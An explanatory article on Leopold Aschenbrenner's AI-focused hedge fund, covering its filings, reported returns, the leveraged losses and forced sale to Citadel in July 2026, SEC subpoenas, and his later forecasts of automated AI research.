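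Two early trades made Aschenbrenner's reputation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, apparently trained cheaply, and AI shares fell because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. Aschenbrenner and Shulman thought this was an overreaction and bought, according to Graham Duncan, who invests in the fund and advises it. The fund also held options on about $459 million of Intel shares, which rose that summer after the US government and Nvidia bought stakes in the company. Some observers attribute this to luck, and neither purchase follows from anything in the essay.

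The fund also held a stake in Anthropic, the private company that develops the Claude models. By mid-2026 the stake was one of the fund's largest investments. The fund took short positions in industries that it expected AI to hurt, including software. In a short position, a fund borrows shares, sells them and profits if it can buy them back for less. These bets fit the essay's forecast of AI agents that work like remote employees, since such agents could replace some of the products that software firms sell.

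### What the 13F filings show

Most public knowledge of these positions comes from 13F filings, in which large investment managers report their US-listed shares and options every quarter. Managers have up to 45 days after the quarter ends to file, so the reports are out of date when they appear. The filings don't cover short positions, private holdings such as the Anthropic stake, most shares listed abroad, or swaps, which are private contracts that can pay out as if the fund owned a share.

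The reported total grew from $254.8 million at the end of 2024 to $5.5 billion a year later and $13.7 billion in March 2026, according to Arkolith, a site that compiles the filings. Blarkad's *Situational Awareness Partners LP* shows that options accounted for $9.8 billion of the March total, and the shares were worth only about $3.9 billion. Interactive Brokers mistook the March total for the assets the fund held.

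A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a set price, and gains value when the share rises. A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a set price, and gains value when the share falls. Managers report both at the value of the shares they cover, which is usually far more than the options cost. If a fund pays $5 a share for puts on one million shares of a chipmaker trading at $100, it reports a $100 million position but has spent $5 million, and cannot lose more than that on the puts.

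The March 2026 filing included large puts on chipmakers. It did not give their cost, their expiry dates or the prices at which the fund could sell. The filing alone does not show whether Aschenbrenner expected chip shares to fall or was insuring his other AI investments against a general fall. Adding the puts to the total also mixes bets on falling prices with bets on rising ones.

Another filing gave gross assets of $9.3 billion in spring 2026. Gross assets include investments bought with borrowed money, so this figure does not show how much belonged to the investors either.

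### Reported returns

The fund's first published return was 47% after fees for the first half of 2025, against about 6% for the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The Wall Street Journal next reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the fund had returned about 270% after fees for 2026 through May and more than 1,000% since it began, according to Barchart's summary of the report. Aschenbrenner reported a return of 439% for the first half of 2026, according to the Financial Times, as cited by The Decoder.

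| Period | Reported return | Reported assets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 47% after fees | Over $1.5 billion by October 2025 | Goldman |
| January–May 2026 | About 270% after fees | Over $20 billion | Unnamed people, via the Journal and Barchart |
| January–June 2026 | 439% | $45 billion at peak | Aschenbrenner, via the FT (return); CNBC (assets); both in The Decoder |

There is no public evidence that anyone audited these figures. A directory profile, *Situational Awareness Partners LP*, lists KPMG as the auditor of the fund's annual accounts, but an annual audit does not certify returns announced partway through a year.

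The figures are compatible. The two numbers reported for May together imply that the fund had roughly tripled its investors' money by the end of 2025. If the May and June figures use the same basis, the fund gained about 46% in June alone, which would have turned $20 billion into about $29 billion. The rest of the reported $45 billion must reflect new money, borrowing or a different way of counting. The fund was borrowing heavily when it made these gains, and it lost 65% in the following quarter.

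### A forecaster with a stake in the forecast

Soon after Aschenbrenner announced the fund, some effective altruists objected that he and his investors would now profit from rapid progress towards a technology he considered dangerous. They feared this would give him a reason to favour speed over safety, and that backers such as Patrick Collison cared more about economic growth than AI risk. They also worried that his call for the US to stay ahead of China would intensify a race. A former OpenAI governance researcher later told Goldman that some people who worry about existential risk "basically think he sold out".

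Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and former roommate of Aschenbrenner's, called the fund a "theory of change". Douglas argued that Aschenbrenner gained credibility with people who would ignore another essay by betting on his own forecast. Even the early critics acknowledged that profits might one day pay for safety work, and that Aschenbrenner had turned down OpenAI's equity offer. He declined to comment for Goldman's 2025 profile, but his spokesperson said Aschenbrenner had almost all his net worth in the fund. That supports the claim that he believes his forecast, but it also increases his conflict of interest.

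The fund probably did little to speed up AI directly. When it bought listed shares from other investors, the companies received none of the money, and its capital was small compared with what cloud companies were spending. Aschenbrenner's influence is the stronger reason for concern. During the DeepSeek sell-off, a major technology fund reportedly held on to its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." He was also holding private discussions with policymakers, and in the essay he had urged Washington to make it easier to build gas plants and data centres, which could benefit companies the fund later invested in.

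However, some of his advice conflicted with his holdings. He predicted and supported a government takeover of the leading labs, which could have wiped out much of the value of a private stake in Anthropic.

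## The forced sale of July 2026 and the fund since then

The fund kept its Anthropic stake through the summer of 2026, but it nearly collapsed because Aschenbrenner had bought so many listed shares with borrowed money.

### How a fall becomes a forced sale

Hedge funds borrow from prime brokers, the divisions of large banks that lend to funds and hold their investments as security. Leverage is the value of a fund's investments divided by its own capital. When the investments lose value, a prime broker can issue a margin call, a demand for more cash or other collateral, and a fund that cannot meet it has to sell investments.

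The figures below are illustrative, not the fund's own. A fund has 100 of its own capital, borrows 200 and invests all 300. The investments then fall by 20%.

| Stage | Investments | Debt | Own capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 | 200 | 100 | 3 |
| After a 20% fall | 240 | 200 | 40 | 6 |
| After selling 120 to repay debt | 120 | 80 | 40 | 3 |

The debt stays the same, so the whole loss of 60 comes out of the fund's capital. Leverage doubles although the fund has bought nothing, and to return to 3 the fund has to sell half of its remaining investments. In general, if investments fall by a fraction f, leverage rises from L to L(1 − f) / (1 − Lf). The fund loses all its capital once the fall reaches 1/L, which is a third at a leverage of 3 and a quarter at a leverage of 4.

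Short positions add to the danger because a losing short position grows as the share price rises. When a large fund sells, it also pushes prices down, which lowers the value of its remaining holdings and can trigger another margin call.

### The last week of July

AI shares fell throughout July as investors worried about the cost of data centres and higher interest rates. Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave, which had been among the fund's largest disclosed holdings in March, each lost more than 35% in July, according to Faber's 2026 CNBC report, *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*. Meanwhile, the software companies the fund had bet against, such as Adobe, rose sharply.

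On 24 July Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had "not been immune" to the sell-off. He said it was one of the best times to buy since early 2025 and invited them to add money on 1 August, according to The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called*, which cites the Financial Times.

His position collapsed within days. Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and bet against those shares, expecting it to be forced to sell, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Roytburg (2026) in Fortune. Banks demanded more collateral, the fund sold shares to raise it, and prices fell further. By Wednesday 29 July, Aschenbrenner was also looking for buyers for the fund's private holdings. Bloomberg reported that he had approached the investment firms Sequoia and Greenoaks about investments that included $3.5 billion of the Anthropic stake, and that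 the deal fell apart. A spokesman told CNBC that reports of the fund offering that stake were "not accurate".

Aschenbrenner negotiated past midnight with Ken Griffin's investment firm, Citadel, and its rival Millennium. Before trading opened on Thursday 30 July, Citadel bought most of the public portfolio at more than 10% below market value, and the fund used the cash to repay its lenders. CTech's *25-year-old AI investor’s $16 billion bet hits a brutal reality check* puts the portfolio at about $16 billion, on which a 10% discount would cost $1.6 billion. Shares the fund had owned rose that day after news of the sale came out, by 15% to 29% according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026).

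In a letter the same day, Aschenbrenner told investors that the portfolio had fallen 67% in July but was still up 80% for the year. "We let you down this month," he wrote in the letter, which Reuters saw (Sen and Saini, 2026). He compared the episode to a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability", and said he had removed all the leverage.

Fortune (2026) reported that the trading firm Jane Street, one of the fund's backers, lost about $15 billion in July as the fund's troubles pushed down share prices. It said this was Jane Street's first losing month in about a decade.

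### Conflicting figures

CNBC put the fund's assets at $45 billion at the start of July, but Faber's first report gave $24 billion and the Journal well over $20 billion. The lower figures probably predate June's gains and new investments. The fund gave investors an estimated loss of $30 billion, according to *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* (Lutz, 2026), which summarizes Stephen Witt's New Yorker profile of Aschenbrenner. Witt calls it the largest such loss in hedge-fund history. That estimate matches a 67% loss on $45 billion, which would have left about $15 billion. The Free Press (2026) puts the loss at $35 billion, which matches reports that $10 billion was left from the $45 billion peak, so at least one of these figures is imprecise.

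Reports of the fund's leverage are also inexact. Roytburg gives the Journal's figure as three to four times, which he explains as borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. By the definition above, that would be a leverage of four to five. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, gives roughly four to one. At that level, a 25% fall in the total value of the fund's holdings would have wiped out its capital. The fund's main shares fell further than that, yet it kept a third of its capital, so probably either the high leverage applied only to the listed shares or Aschenbrenner reduced it as prices fell.

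The Next Web reported that the fund had sold its entire public portfolio. Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026), in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*, gave a more specific account in the Journal, reporting that Citadel bought only the part financed with borrowed money and the fund kept the rest. It is therefore safer to say that the fund sold most of its public portfolio.

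The Chinese financial site JRJ (2026) reported that by August Citadel had disposed of more than 80% of what it bought, through nearly 100 large trades worth over $4 billion. That total seems too low for a $16 billion portfolio, 80% of which would be nearly $13 billion. It may leave out some of the sales, or may subtract short positions from shares owned.

### Inexperience, timing and borrowing

Critics pointed out that Aschenbrenner had never traded professionally before starting the fund. Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, told The Free Press that the lesson was "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly criterion is a formula for how much to stake on a favourable bet to make money grow as fast as possible in the long run. For an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, the formula gives a stake of 20% of one's money each time. If the true chance is 55%, the right stake is 10%,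 and an investor who overestimates the odds and keeps staking 20% will make almost nothing in the long run, even though each bet is favourable.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor, reached a similar conclusion in August. According to Huxiu, he wrote that the problem was not the bet on AI but that conviction had made the positions too large. The Decoder likewise argued that the thesis could be correct even though the timing and leverage were wrong. The rebound on 30 July supports this view, since an investor who had owned the same shares without debt could have waited for it. But AI shares fell steeply again in October, so the July rebound does not show that the thesis was right.

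Inexperience explains only part of the failure. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Bank of America all lent to the fund, and Jane Street invested in it. Before July, however, the bank Jefferies had refused to act as a prime broker because it was worried about how the fund hedged its bets, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

Semafor compared the episode to the 2021 collapse of Archegos, an investment firm that had made concentrated bets with borrowed money. Archegos's lenders suffered heavy losses, whereas Situational Awareness repaid its lenders and its own investors bore the loss.

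### What investors experienced

The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September. An investor's return therefore depended on when they joined. The table shows the value of 100 invested on each of three dates. Its first row also uses the quarterly returns for 2025 that Varun (2026) lists in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, and assumes that all the figures are on the same basis.

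| Date of investment | Value at end of June 2026 | Value at end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | About 1,640 | About 575 |
| 1 January 2026 | 539 | About 189 |
| 30 June 2026 | 100 | 35 |

Someone who joined at the end of June would need a gain of 186% to get back to 100.

Much of the fund's money seems to have come in late. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the fund had just over $4 billion at the start of 2026 and about ten times that by June. A 439% return would have turned $4 billion into about $22 billion. If the fund reached $40 billion or more, much of the rest came from new money and the gains on it.

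If $20 billion of it had arrived at the end of June, investors would have put in $24 billion in all, counting the $4 billion they had in January. By the end of September they would have had about $14.5 billion. Together they would have lost over $9 billion in a year for which the fund reported a gain of 88.5%.

The fund's US fundraising notices, filed on Form D, neither confirm nor rule out such a late rush. They record $1.76 billion for the main vehicle, but only up to March 2026, so any money beyond that must have come in later or through other vehicles.

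### The portfolio after the sale

The total in the fund's 13F filings, its quarterly reports of US-listed shares and options, fell by 92% in the third quarter. It stood at $1.58 billion on 30 September, according to Xiaojing (2026), writing for Tencent's technology news service. The fund did not lose 92% of its capital, because selling shares to repay debt reduces a fund's reported holdings but not its capital. In the example above, the forced sale halves the investments from 240 to 120 and leaves the capital at 40. The filings also omitted the fund's cash and its Anthropic stake, which was still private in September.

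Aschenbrenner was investing again within about a week of the sale. Stanciuc reported a $400 million bet on 6 August. By the end of September the fund owned more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. The fund also had much smaller stakes in companies such as the Bitcoin miners CleanSpark and IREN, and call options on Nebius, Sandisk and Bloom Energy.

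SharonAI fell 58% in October and another 11% in the first half of November. If the fund kept its whole stake, it lost about $275 million, or less than 3% of a $10 billion fund. IREN fell 41% and Nebius 35% in October. The filing does not show whether the fund still held any of these positions when they fell, and the 88.5% gain covers only the period before October.

The fund's stake in Anthropic, bought in early 2025, matters far more to its future. Reports in July and November valued the stake at about $5 billion, which could be as much as half of the fund's remaining assets. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. After the listing, public shares made up about 70% of the portfolio and private companies 30%, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). Aschenbrenner told investors he might reduce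 the Anthropic holding, though he remained very positive about its price.

In November the Financial Times reported that Aschenbrenner was discussing a relaunch, informally called "Situational Awareness 2.0", with banks and investors. The plans included borrowing again and perhaps raising money in 2027, but he had not settled either. JPMorgan has withdrawn its lending, and he has held talks with Jefferies, which once turned the fund down. The firm has grown from eight employees to about 30.

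### The SEC's subpoenas

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has sent subpoenas to banks that dealt with the fund. The New York Times first reported the subpoenas in August, and Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, confirmed them for Bloomberg through their own sources. Citing the Times, Dina (2026), in *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money*, names the banks as Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America. JRJ reported that the SEC wants details of the fund's trades and its communications with the lenders.

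The inquiry is at an early, information-gathering stage, according to the reports. The SEC has not publicly accused Aschenbrenner, the fund or any of the banks of wrongdoing, and Parmar and colleagues note that such inquiries can end without action. The fund said regulators could be expected to examine any prominent fund with large gains or losses, and promised to cooperate.

A theory also spread on X that Citadel had talked up the chance of an interest rate rise to push AI shares down before buying them. The Next Web called this speculation.

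### The letter of November 2026

Aschenbrenner reported the third-quarter loss in a 167-page letter dated 24 November. He said he had restructured the portfolio and was looking for an experienced chief risk officer (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). The fund had stopped borrowing, suspended short selling and temporarily closed to new money. He expected to sell short again one day and possibly to borrow, though less than before. "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never," he wrote. He admitted to Witt that he had shown "an arrogant West Coast attitude" towards East Coast investors and said that the market had humbled him.

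None of this made his forecasts more cautious. He still assumes, as in his 2024 essay, that effective compute grows tenfold a year, but he now adds that AI does part of the research. According to Xiaojing's account of the letter, AI agents at Anthropic work 19 hours for every hour a human researcher works, and each engineer delivers more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. The evaluator METR, using Anthropic's internal data, estimated that by October models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research.

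Aschenbrenner infers that algorithms now improve at two to three times their old pace and AI as a whole at 1.5 to two times. The second range follows from the first if hardware progress is unchanged and counts for half of the total. For 2027 he expects two to six years of progress at the 2024 pace, with three as the middle estimate. By the same arithmetic, three years of progress in a single year would require algorithms to improve at about five times their old pace, roughly double the rate he infers today.

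The Chinese news site Phoenix (2026) gives his timetable:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| June 2027 | Claude automates half of Anthropic's research and development |
| November 2027 | Claude automates 95% of it |
| End of 2027 | Automated AI researchers surpass humans |
| 2028 | Full superintelligence |

He notes in the letter that he assumed the curve behind the forecasts for Claude and did not fit it to data. This matters because the step from 50% to 95% in five months depends on the curve's shape. Huxiu adds that most of the evidence comes from the companies' own reports, and that power supply and the time experiments take could slow progress.

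Anthropic's figures also measure how much work agents do, not how much of the research they could do alone. Agents could write most of a lab's code and run its experiments while people still supplied the best ideas, but 95% automation would leave people very little to do.

Aschenbrenner also predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will have combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion in early 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months. The combined total of about $131 billion would have to grow more than sevenfold in little over a year to meet the forecast. Huxiu gives the letter's growth rate for the labs' revenue as about fourfold a year, which would produce less than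 $600 billion by then.

He says the total could come from AI companies capturing about 3% of the world's white-collar pay, which he puts at $30 trillion a year, or from 50,000 businesses each spending $20 million a year. These calculations show that customers could afford to pay that much, but not that they will do so that soon. Professional investors generally expect Anthropic's annualised revenue to reach $120 billion to $200 billion by the end of 2027, according to Phoenix. If Aschenbrenner is right, his largest private investment of the past two years is worth far more than its market price.

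The change Aschenbrenner expects has not yet appeared in the wider economy. Witt notes that US output was on course to grow by about 3% in 2026, compared with the 10% or more he has predicted. In an August survey, workers who used AI said it saved them about 2% of their time. Aschenbrenner told Witt that 2027 would be the last year to feel "a little normal".
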